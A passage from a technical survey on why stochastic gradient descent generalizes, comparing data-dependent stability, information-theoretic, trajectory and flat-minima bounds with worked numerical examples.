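Even then, the bound is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m is at least 4 and increases with the smoothness constant β. The bound therefore approaches zero as n grows only if the number of passes grows more slowly than n^(1/m). Ma and colleagues check their assumptions on a small example with H = 3, for which m is about 34. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.92 after one pass and exceeds the largest possible gap, 1.83, after three. The loss in this example doesn't depend on the data, so the true gap is zero. Doubling the number of passes without weakening the bound would take about 17 billion times as many examples.

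## Weaker and data-dependent forms of stability

Researchers have proposed several stability measures that depend on the data distribution, which the random-label argument doesn't rule out. These measures improve on uniform stability when the loss is smooth and the problem is easy in some respect, for example when SGD starts from a good model or some model fits almost every example. So far, none has led to a bound that distinguishes the first pass from the second on nonsmooth losses.

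### Starting from a good model

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, let the stability value depend on the data distribution and on the starting point w₀. They define it as

sup over i of E ( f(A(S), z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) ),

where S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the training set S with example i replaced by a fresh example z. The expectation runs over training sets, z and the algorithm's random choices. This is on-average stability with its sign, except that it takes the largest value over positions i instead of the average. It bounds the expected gap from above.

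For smooth convex losses and step sizes c/√t, their bound after T steps is of order

√(c(F(w₀) − F(w⋆))) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where σ² limits the variance of the gradient from one example to another. With c = 1 and T = n = 10,000, the two terms are 0.001 times the square root of the starting point's excess risk, and 0.01σ. The uniform bound for these step sizes is of order 0.01. A better starting point therefore lowers the bound noticeably only if σ is less than about a tenth of that square root.

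The proof uses the fact that the replaced example separates the two runs by an amount proportional to the size of the gradients, which tend to be small near the optimum. Kuzborskij and Lampert bound the gradients by showing how far test error falls during training. Like the online-to-batch argument, this step requires every example to be new, so the theorem covers only the first pass.

For nonconvex losses with step sizes c/t, the uniform bound of Hardt and colleagues grows like T^(βc/(βc+1)). Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β with a quantity that is, up to logarithmic factors,

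min{ β, E‖∇²f(w₀, z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(F(w₀) − F(w⋆)))) },

where ρ limits how fast the curvature changes. SGD is therefore more stable if it starts where the loss is flat and already low. They suggest using this to choose between several pretrained models before training on a new task.

They also computed both bounds for a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their bound was about ten times lower than the uniform one, and lower still when SGD started from a partly trained network. However, the theorem requires c to be at most 1/(4(2β log T)²). With their estimate of β, about 1,692, this limit is below 10⁻⁹ for any run longer than about 110 steps. They used c = 0.001, so the computed values are not guarantees for that network.

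### Training losses in place of the Lipschitz constant

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allow SGD to repeat examples. Their measure, *on-average model stability*, is an average version of argument stability. In its mean-square form, an algorithm has stability ε if

E (1/n) Σᵢ ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ≤ ε².

The main idea is that a smooth loss has a small gradient wherever the loss itself is small. If f is β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers it by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β). A loss that is never negative can't fall below zero, so

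‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β f(w).

Now compare two runs of with-replacement SGD on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾. For η up to 2/β, a step on a shared example can't move them apart. A step on the replaced example increases their distance by at most

η√(2β) ( √f(w_t, zᵢ) + √f(w_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z′ᵢ) ).

The two square roots have the same expected value because zᵢ and z′ᵢ are interchangeable. SGD draws position i with probability 1/n at each step, whatever the current model. Averaging over i turns the losses on single examples into the training error, which gives

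E (1/n) Σᵢ ‖w_T − w_T⁽ⁱ⁾‖ ≤ (2/n) Σ_t η E√(2β F_S(w_t)).

The uniform bound has the same form, with L in place of the square root. The proof uses only the training error of each model SGD visits, so it doesn't matter whether examples repeat. A similar calculation for the mean-square form gives

ε² ≤ (8eβ/n)(1 + T/n) Σ_t η² E F_S(w_t).

The same inequality for gradients also improves the step from stability to the gap:

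E ( F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) ) ≤ ε√(2β E F_S(A(S))) + βε²/2.

Low training error therefore keeps the two runs close together and reduces how much the remaining distance between them affects the loss.

Suppose that one model w⋆ has zero loss on every example, with β = 1, n = 10,000, a step size of 1/2 and a starting point at distance 1 from w⋆. Lei and Ying's optimisation bound limits the sum of the training errors along the way to 2, however long the run. After n steps, ε² is at most 0.0022, the gap of the average model is at most 0.0020, and its excess risk is at most 0.0022. After 10n steps, the bound on the gap rises to 0.0067. For L = 1, the uniform stability bound for the n-step run is 1. Even with the best step size, the method of Hardt and colleagues guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.0173 after one pass. In general, the excess risk on such problems is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

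If every model has a substantial test error, the training errors don't approach zero and the rate returns to 1/√n. Even then, Lei and Ying's approach doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so it applies to squared error on an unbounded domain. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* extends the approach to momentum. A momentum parameter of 0.9 worsens the stability bound by a factor of order (1 − 0.9)^(−3/2), or about 32.

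### How smooth the loss has to be

Lei and Ying also consider losses between the smooth and nonsmooth cases. They assume that for some α between 0 and 1 and a constant C,

‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ C‖w − v‖^α.

The loss is smooth when α = 1 and may have kinks when α = 0. For example, in regression, the absolute error raised to a power q between 1 and 2 satisfies this condition with α = q − 1.

When α is below 1, a step on a shared example can separate two runs, and the squared distance grows by up to order η^(2/(1−α)) per step. For n = 10,000, the results are as follows, without constants:

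| α | Distance after n draws, η = 0.01 | Draws needed for excess risk of order 0.01 | Step size for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 400,000 | 0.00025 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The loss therefore does not need to be fully smooth. Stability explains low test error after n draws even when the loss is the absolute error raised to the power 1.5, but not when it is the absolute error itself.

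For α = 0, the training errors also disappear from the bound, because they enter with the exponent 2α/(1 + α). This leaves a distance of order η√T, as in the bound of Bassily and colleagues, with the same form in every pass. A better proof couldn't improve this order, because the average distance is that large on the problems that Koren and colleagues constructed for one pass and for n draws with replacement.

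### Curvature and noise in place of dimension

*On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* analyzes how the shape of the loss and of the gradient noise affects test error. A matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, and a matrix Σ bounds the covariance of the gradient across examples. The *effective dimension* is tr(H⁻¹Σ), which adds up the noise in each direction divided by the curvature in that direction.

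Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. If the gradient variances are also 1 and 0.01, the effective dimension is 2. If the variances are swapped, it is about 100, because noise can push the model far in the flat direction. A bound based on uniform stability can't reflect this difference, because the noise depends on the data distribution, which uniform stability doesn't take into account.

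The paper measures the mean-square distance between two runs in a weighted norm, ‖v‖²_M = vᵀMv. SGD multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix P, called a preconditioner. If each step on a shared example brings the two runs closer by a fixed proportion, the squared distance is of order

tr(PMPΣ) (η/n + 1/n²).

Repeated examples complicate the proof because once SGD has trained on zᵢ, its gradient on zᵢ need not have covariance Σ. The parallel run has never used zᵢ, so its gradient there behaves like one on a fresh example. For a smooth loss, the gradients of the two models on zᵢ differ by at most a constant times the distance between the models. The effect of repetition is therefore at most proportional to that distance, and if n is large enough, the shared steps shrink the distance faster than repetition increases it. The argument fails if the loss has a kink, because two models on either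 side of the kink can have very different gradients however close they are.

The best choice of P is H⁻¹. The bound on excess risk after t steps is then of order

tr(H⁻¹Σ) (1/t + 1/√(nt) + 1/n).

In units of tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n, this falls from 3 after n steps to 1.75 after 4n and 1.11 after 100n.

Other preconditioners can be much worse after a single pass. If all the noise lies in the steepest direction, plain SGD with step sizes suited to the flattest direction has an excess risk at least κ times the optimal order, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Yan and colleagues found the same dependence on κ for one pass of linear regression. Once training has converged, the choice of preconditioner does not matter, because they all lead to the same minimiser.

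### Sensitivity that depends on the test point

Removing a picture of a plane from the training data is likely to affect a model's predictions for other planes more than its predictions for cats. Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, build this into the definition. An algorithm has *locally elastic stability* b if, for every training set S, every example zᵢ in it and every test point z,

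| f(A(S), z) − f(A(S without zᵢ), z) | ≤ b(zᵢ, z).

Uniform stability would use the largest value of b. Deng and colleagues instead average b over the test point z and take the largest value only over the removed example.

They estimated both quantities for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, retraining only its last layer. On average, removing a training image of a plane affected the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. The largest effect of any one removal on any one test image was 3.05, while the largest average effect was 0.02. For a network whose earlier layers were random, the values were 1.73 and 0.04.

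For SGD on smooth convex losses, the sensitivity is at most

b(zᵢ, z) = (L + L(zᵢ)) L(z) ηT/n,

where L(z) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss on z alone, and L is the largest such constant. Suppose L(z) is 1 for 1% of examples and 0.1 for the rest. In the running example, with η = 0.01 and one pass, the largest value of b is 0.02. Its largest average over test points is only about 0.0022.

To obtain a bound on the gap, Deng and colleagues assume that b(zᵢ, z) = B(zᵢ, z)/n for a bounded function B that doesn't depend on n. Let B̄ be the largest average of B over test points and M the largest possible loss. Then for large enough n, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

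2B̄/n + 2(2B̄ + M) √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

This bound is still far too large to explain the image classifier's test error. If 3.05 and 0.02 are the actual changes in loss, as the paper's notation implies, then B̄ is 1,000 for 50,000 training images. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 49, while the corresponding bound from uniform stability is about 3,300. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that M is typically very large for neural networks.

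The assumption that b shrinks like 1/n is essential, because the average change in loss over test points can be small even when the model overfits. In the regression problem with 10,000 equally likely features, removing a training example can change the loss after very long training by 0.5, but only on test points with the same feature. So the average change over test points is at most 0.00005, yet the gap between training and test error is 0.18 for 10,000 examples. The gap depends on how much training on an example lowers the loss on that same example, and a random test point rarely shares the example's feature. The theorem doesn't apply here because some training sets contain a given feature only once, so b can be 0.5 for any n.

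The same assumption implies uniform stability of order 1/n, so it excludes SGD on nonsmooth losses at the usual step size, where uniform stability can be constant in both the first and second passes. Even for smooth losses, the bound on b after a full pass with η = 1/√n shrinks only like 1/√n, which is too slow to satisfy the assumption.

### From the average training set to a particular one

Another line of work keeps uniform stability and improves the guarantee it gives for a single training set. Feldman and Vondrák improved Bousquet and Elisseeff's original result in 2018 and 2019, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved it further in 2020. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) then removed the last factor of log n.

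Each of these bounds has a term for stability and a term for ordinary sampling error. The sampling term is of order M√(log(1/δ)/n) throughout, or about 0.02 for n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and M = 1. The table gives the stability term without constants, first for a stability value of 0.02, as for one pass over a smooth loss, and then for a value of 1:

| Result | Stability term | ε_stab = 0.02 | ε_stab = 1 |
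|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε_stab √(n log(1/δ)) | 4.3 | 215 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(ε_stab M log(1/δ)) | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε_stab log n log(n/δ) | 2.5 | 127 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | ε_stab log n log(1/δ) | 0.85 | 42 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε_stab log(1/δ) | 0.09 | 4.6 |

In the last column, every bound exceeds the largest possible loss. These results reduce how much the bound loosens in going from the average training set to a particular one, but when the uniform stability value is 1, the bound on the average gap is already vacuous. They therefore can't explain the first pass of SGD over a nonsmooth loss. The constants also matter for smooth losses. With those in the 2026 proof, a stability value of 0.02 gives a bound of about 8, and the value must fall to about 0.002 for the bound to drop below 1.

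Let f̄(z) be the loss on z averaged over many independent training sets. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split the gap into the gap of f̄ and a remainder. The gap of f̄ is ordinary sampling error because f̄ doesn't depend on the training set at hand. The remainder contains the effect of training on these particular examples. The factor of log n came from the 2020 proof, which controlled this effect by partitioning the examples at about log n different scales, each of which added to the bound. The new proof handles all the examples together.

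The improvement is useful when the minimiser is already stable. If the training error has curvature λ, its minimiser has an expected excess risk of order L²/(λn), which is 0.01 when L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability 99% but is 100 times larger, at 1. A 2021 bound by Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduces this to about 0.42, and the new bound reduces it to about 0.05, again ignoring constants.

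*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a learner whose gap reaches the order of the 2026 bound. Each example has an enormous number of random signs, and occasionally one of these signs is positive in at least five eighths of the training examples by chance. The learner then lowers its predictions on examples where that sign is positive. It does so gradually as the count of positive signs rises, so no single example has much influence. All labels are zero, so the lower predictions reduce the training error. On fresh examples the sign is balanced and the changes cancel.

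The test error in this construction is exactly half the loss range for every training set, and only the training error varies. The result therefore shows how large the gap between the two can be for a given stability value, but it doesn't show training data making test error worse. Dewasurendra concludes that a sharper guarantee for a particular algorithm must use more information, such as curvature or data-dependent stability.

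### The limit of any bound on the absolute gap

Even if a stability measure uses more information about the data, it can't be smaller than the absolute gap between training and test error if it bounds that gap. On the benign-underfitting problem, one-pass SGD has a test error close to the minimum, but the gap doesn't shrink as n grows. Uniform stability must therefore be constant on this problem, and so must on-average model stability, because L times the average parameter distance also bounds the absolute gap. This is why Koren and colleagues call one-pass SGD "not stable in any sense".

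Kuzborskij and Lampert's definition avoids this limit because it keeps the sign. The gap in benign underfitting is negative, and their measure can be negative as well. With shuffled examples, it equals the expected gap, so it distinguishes one pass from two. At the usual step size, it is at most of order 1/√n after one pass on any convex Lipschitz problem, but it can be a positive constant after two.

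However, this comparison adds nothing to what is already known about the gap, since their own bound doesn't cover nonsmooth losses. Even with a direct proof that the signed measure is small, the high training error of benign underfitting would still have to be added to get the test error.

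## Information bounds, trajectory bounds and flatness

Some explanations of test error rely on how much information a model holds about its training data, the set of models SGD visits, or the shape of the training loss around the final model, rather than on comparing runs on neighbouring training sets. The test for each is whether it predicts low test error after one pass over the training data with a nonsmooth loss, and possible failure after two.

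### Information about the training set

A model that didn't depend on its training set would have the same expected error on the training examples as on new ones. Any expected gap between training and test error therefore requires some dependence, which mutual information measures. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the mutual information between the model w and its n training examples is I nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)) in size.

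Mutual information can be enormous because a single real-valued parameter can store the entire training set, as in the construction for the second pass. Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed *conditional mutual information* (CMI) in 2020 to avoid this problem. They draw n pairs of examples and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. CMI is the information that the trained model gives about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. Each pair contributes at most one bit, and the expected gap is at most √(2 CMI/n), with CMI in nats.

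In the earlier example, each observation is 1 with probability 0.6 and the learner returns the majority value. With one training example, the learner returns that example. The model reveals the coin flip when the two members of the pair differ, which happens with probability 0.48, and gives no information about it otherwise. CMI is therefore 0.48 bits, the bound is 0.82 and the true gap is 0.48. With five examples, CMI is about 0.59 bits, the bound is 0.40 and the gap is 0.166. Uniform stability is 1 in both cases. Since the model is always 0 or 1, CMI never exceeds one bit, so with 1,001 examples the bound is at most 0.037.

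### Accurate models in high dimension

The bound is less favourable for models with many parameters. For L-Lipschitz convex losses and parameter vectors of length at most R, it becomes LR√(8 CMI/n). In the running example (n = 10,000, L = R = 1), reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a CMI of at most 0.18 bits for the whole training set.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that accurate learners can't generally have low conditional mutual information (CMI). In their problem, each of the d coordinates of an example z is ±1/√d, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩ for w in the unit ball. With n training examples and d at least of order n² log n, every learner that achieves excess risk ε on all distributions has CMI at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution. About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn this problem, and at that sample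 size CMI is of order n, so the CMI generalization bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

An accurate model has to point roughly along the mean of the distribution. The learner can only estimate the mean from its examples, so the model is slightly aligned with each of them. Suppose the model is the average of 100 examples with 10,000 coordinates, and the true mean is zero. Its inner product with a training example is about 0.01, while its inner product with a fresh example is typically about 0.001 in size, so anyone who has the model can tell the two apart. Attias and colleagues use this principle to build an adversary that identifies a constant fraction of the training set and rarely mistakes a fresh example for a training example.

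The generalization gap is small on this problem. Uniform convergence holds for linear losses and bounds the gap by about 0.01, and the stability bound for one pass of SGD is 0.02. The CMI bound fails, even though these two older approaches work.

A learner can lower its CMI per example by discarding data. If it trains on only 1/ε² examples out of n, CMI stays at order 1/ε², but the bound reaches ε only when n is of order 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 100 million examples instead of 10,000.

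Earlier, in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023), Livni showed that the plain mutual information of every accurate learner can grow with dimension, so bounds based on it can depend on dimension, as uniform convergence does. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022), Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent with n² or more small steps, where stability gives the optimal order of test error. They proved that mutual information and CMI bounds can't match this order, and nor can PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the learned distribution over models with one fixed in advance. Adding Gaussian noise to the final model doesn't make the bounds match, because noise strong enough to hide the training data raises the loss too much.

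Like any measure that bounds the absolute gap, CMI doesn't distinguish low test error from high. It is of order n both after one pass on the benign-underfitting problem and after two passes on the missed-direction problem.

### Watching only the losses

CMI may be large because it counts information in the parameters that never affects a prediction. In 2023, Wang and Mao proposed a version that uses only the difference between the model's losses on the two members of each pair. This *loss-difference CMI* is never larger than CMI, and it still bounds the gap, because the expected gap is the average difference between the losses on the unused and used members.

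Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves that accuracy forces loss-difference CMI to be large too. The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss that has a nonzero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, plus certain penalties on the size of w, and a similar result holds without a penalty. If the dimension is at least a constant multiple of n and the number of examples is optimal, every accurate learner that stays in the unit ball has a loss-difference CMI of order n bits on some distribution. If the observer sees each difference through Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, the order is n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits, where ε is the excess risk. Noise at the scale of ε therefore still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

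Yueksel measured this for ridge regression with a linear loss, where the learned model is the average training example. With 50 to 3,000 examples and 64 times as many dimensions, the measured information was about 0.9 bits per pair. The corresponding bound on the gap stayed near 2.1, while the true gap fell from 0.017 to 0.0003. The theorem guarantees a much smaller constant, about 0.0004 bits per pair in a comparable case, so it is useful only for the order.

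Wang and Mao's bound is loose because it multiplies the information by the full range of the loss, and the difference between two losses can be easy to detect even when it is tiny. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square difference gives a bound of the right order, but the information is then unnecessary. In the ridge experiment, the root-mean-square difference alone bounds the gap and exceeds it by only 12–13%.

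Yueksel also compares two learners, suited to different losses, whose models are rescaled versions of each other. Each model can be computed from the other, so they have the same CMI. But with added noise of standard deviation n^(−2/3) and n = 10,000, the first learner's loss differences carry at most 65 bits, while the second's can carry at least 1,250. So the information in the parameters doesn't determine how much the losses reveal about the training set.

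### Compressing the model first

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) keep CMI but apply it to a compressed copy of the model. They project the model onto a few random dimensions, round the result and map it back. The bound is the CMI bound for the copy plus the amount by which compression changes the expected gap. A few rounded numbers hold little information, so on the problem of Attias and colleagues the new bound is of order 1/√n.

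Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation, because the compressed learner doesn't memorise its data and has a comparable gap. I don't read this as refuting the earlier theorem, which concerns learners with low test error rather than a small gap. For example, a learner that always returns w = 0 memorises nothing and has an expected gap of zero, but on the linear problem its excess risk equals the length of the mean vector.

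### Noise that exists only in the proof

SGD's parameters hold so much information partly because, once the order of the examples is fixed, the algorithm adds no randomness. Neu and colleagues (2021) got round this with *virtual noise*. SGD runs as usual, and the proof follows a second sequence

w̃_{t+1} = w̃_t − η g_t + ξ_t,

where g_t is the gradient at the real model w_t and ξ_t is Gaussian noise. The second sequence is just the real one plus accumulated noise, which makes its information about the data finite and easier to bound. More noise lowers the information but increases the final correction for the difference in loss between the noisy model and the real one.

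The noise in that work has to be fixed before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise covariance at each step depend on the models, examples and gradients so far. The proof can then use more noise in directions where gradients fluctuate and less where the loss is sensitive, without changing SGD.

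This flexibility can loosen the bound. The proof compares the noisy step with a reference step that generally can't use a covariance that depends on the training data, and any mismatch between the two covariances adds to the bound. If there are a million parameters and the noise variance is 10% above the reference in every direction, the mismatch adds about 2,300 nats at a single step. For 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, that alone raises √(I/(2n)) to 0.34. This extra term disappears only if the reference can legitimately use the same covariance, for example because the covariance depends on public information.

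The bound contains the squared distance between SGD's gradient and the gradient of the test error, divided by the noise variance. Partohaghighi notes that this term is a variance only if SGD's gradient is unbiased given the history. That holds in the first pass, but once examples repeat, the term can also contain a bias. The bound therefore comes closer to distinguishing fresh from repeated examples than the other information bounds do. But the variance remains in the first pass, and the bound is again on the absolute gap.

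### Bounds for every model SGD visits

Other researchers bound the largest gap anywhere along the path of training:

sup over w on the path of ( F(w) − F_S(w) ).

Earlier bounds of this kind used the geometry of the path plus a mutual information term that is impractical to compute and may be infinite. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces that term with *random set stability*. This condition requires that for any model on the path for S, even one chosen using knowledge of S, some model on the path for S′ has a similar loss on every test point. If S and S′ differ in J examples, the expected difference in loss must be at most Jβ_n, where β_n is the stability parameter.

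For T visited models and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap is then at most

2√(2 log T/J) + 2Jβ_n

for any J that divides n. The first term measures how well the best of T models could fit random signs on J fresh examples. A larger J lowers it but increases the effect of instability. Balancing the two gives J of order β_n^(−2/3) and a bound of order β_n^(1/3), up to the logarithm. Tuci and colleagues also replace log T with measures of the path's shape, such as the effective number of distinct points on it. Those versions need the loss to be Lipschitz along the path.

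Tuci and colleagues show that β_n is at most L times the sum of the argument stability values at all steps. For one pass over a smooth convex loss in the running example, this sum is 100, although the final model's uniform stability is at most 0.02. Pairing the two runs step by step instead gives β_n = 0.02 for shuffled SGD. Even then, the bound on the largest gap is about 2.7, more than the range of the loss, because it has to cover 10,000 models at once.

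Tuci and colleagues estimated the bound for an image classifier (a vision transformer) and a graph network. They first trained each network to convergence, then continued for 500 steps on new data. These are the results with 64 examples per step, measured as error rates:

| Network | Learning rate | Estimated β_n | Largest gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00047 | 0.102 | 1.04 |
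| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00022 | 0.072 | 0.68 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00026 | 0.055 | 0.76 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00006 | 0.046 | 0.48 |

The bounds are around ten times the measured gaps, and most are below 1, which is respectable for deep networks. But they are probably too low, because the definition of β_n covers every possible test point and the estimate used only 500. The runs start from networks that have already converged, so they give no evidence about the first pass.

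In principle, this approach could distinguish the passes, because the largest *signed* gap can stay small while SGD underfits. For nonsmooth losses, the stability parameter β_n prevents this. In Bassily and colleagues' lower bound, one of the two runs never leaves the origin, so no point on its path is close to where the other run ends, and β_n is already of constant order after one pass.

### Flat minima

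A minimum of the training error is *flat* if small changes to the parameters barely raise the error, and *sharp* if they raise it quickly. Many experiments have linked flat minima to low test error. The link can't be a general law for neural networks, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing any prediction, as Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017. *Flat Minima and Generalization*, by Schliserman and colleagues, shows that the link can fail for smooth convex losses too, even under a very strict definition of flatness, in which a minimum is ρ-flat if the loss is zero everywhere within distance ρ of it.

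Their loss is

f(w, z) = ½ max( 0, √(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + v²) − ρ )²,

where v is one extra parameter that always counts. As in the counterexample to uniform convergence, z switches 2ⁿ coordinates on or off at random, and the training examples are likely to miss one of them. Two minimisers of the training error then compare as follows:

- Set the missed coordinate to 1 and everything else to 0. Any change shorter than ρ leaves the training loss at zero, so the minimum is ρ-flat. But half of all fresh examples switch the coordinate on, and the test error is (1 − ρ)²/4, half the largest possible loss.
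- Set v = ρ and everything else to 0. The loss is zero on every possible example, so the test error is optimal. Increasing v by δ raises the loss to δ²/2, which makes this minimum as sharp as the smoothness of the loss allows.

Flatness of the training error depends only on the training examples, so it doesn't reflect what those examples leave out. But w = 0 is also flat here and has optimal test error. It remains open whether there is a problem on which *all* flat minima are bad.

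Seeking flat minima does not guarantee low excess risk. Sharpness-aware gradient descent takes each gradient at the worst point within distance r of the current model. Schliserman and colleagues prove that its excess risk can be of order η²(r − ρ)²T, even when it converges to a flat minimum. With η of order 1, T = 10,000 and r larger than ρ by about 0.01, this is of order 1. Plain gradient descent and SGD reach order 1/n in the same setting. SAM, an approximation that moves a distance r along the current gradient before computing the next one, can have excess risk of order η²r²T and can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists.

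These examples need at least 2ⁿ parameters and particular choices of r, so they don't show that SAM is harmful in practice. The upper bounds for both methods come from stability. For n steps, a suitable step size and r within about 1/√n of ρ, the test error is at most of order β/n + βr²n. With β = 1 and n = 10,000, this expression is about 0.01 for r = 0.001 and about 1 for r = 0.01.

Flatness doesn't explain the first pass over a nonsmooth loss, because on the benign-underfitting problem SGD doesn't end at a minimum of the training error, flat or sharp.

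### Universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue more radically, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that no theory of this kind can explain why learning succeeds, because the data never determine what happens on unseen inputs. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and equally many give each possible value of f(0), so guessing f(0) = 0 requires a preference that doesn't come from these data. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, since relying on it assumes that the next problem will resemble them.

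Their answer is to prefer short programs. Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of k bits a weight of about 2^(−k). Its total log loss is at most k bits worse than that of any k-bit program, up to a constant. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the difference is at most about 0.001 bits per prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues give the programs access to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the predictor's code contains additional information about the data.

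The strongest objection is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to any predictor a computer can run. For every computable predictor there is another, about equally fast, that confidently makes the opposite predictions and can beat it by an unlimited amount. Ebtekar and colleagues concede this and present Solomonoff induction as an ideal that modern networks may approximate. Their evidence includes a proof that random weights in wide networks disproportionately produce functions that narrower networks can also compute. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether this bias extends to all short programs or what it implies for practical training.

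"Requires" is also too strong for the question about SGD. The one-pass guarantee holds under every data distribution, because it compares SGD only with the best model in the domain. If the labels are pure noise, that model predicts no better than chance, and SGD still has low excess risk. Universal induction addresses why a domain should contain a good model, but it doesn't explain why SGD finds a nearly optimal one in its first pass and can end up with a worse one in its second, using the same domain and training data.
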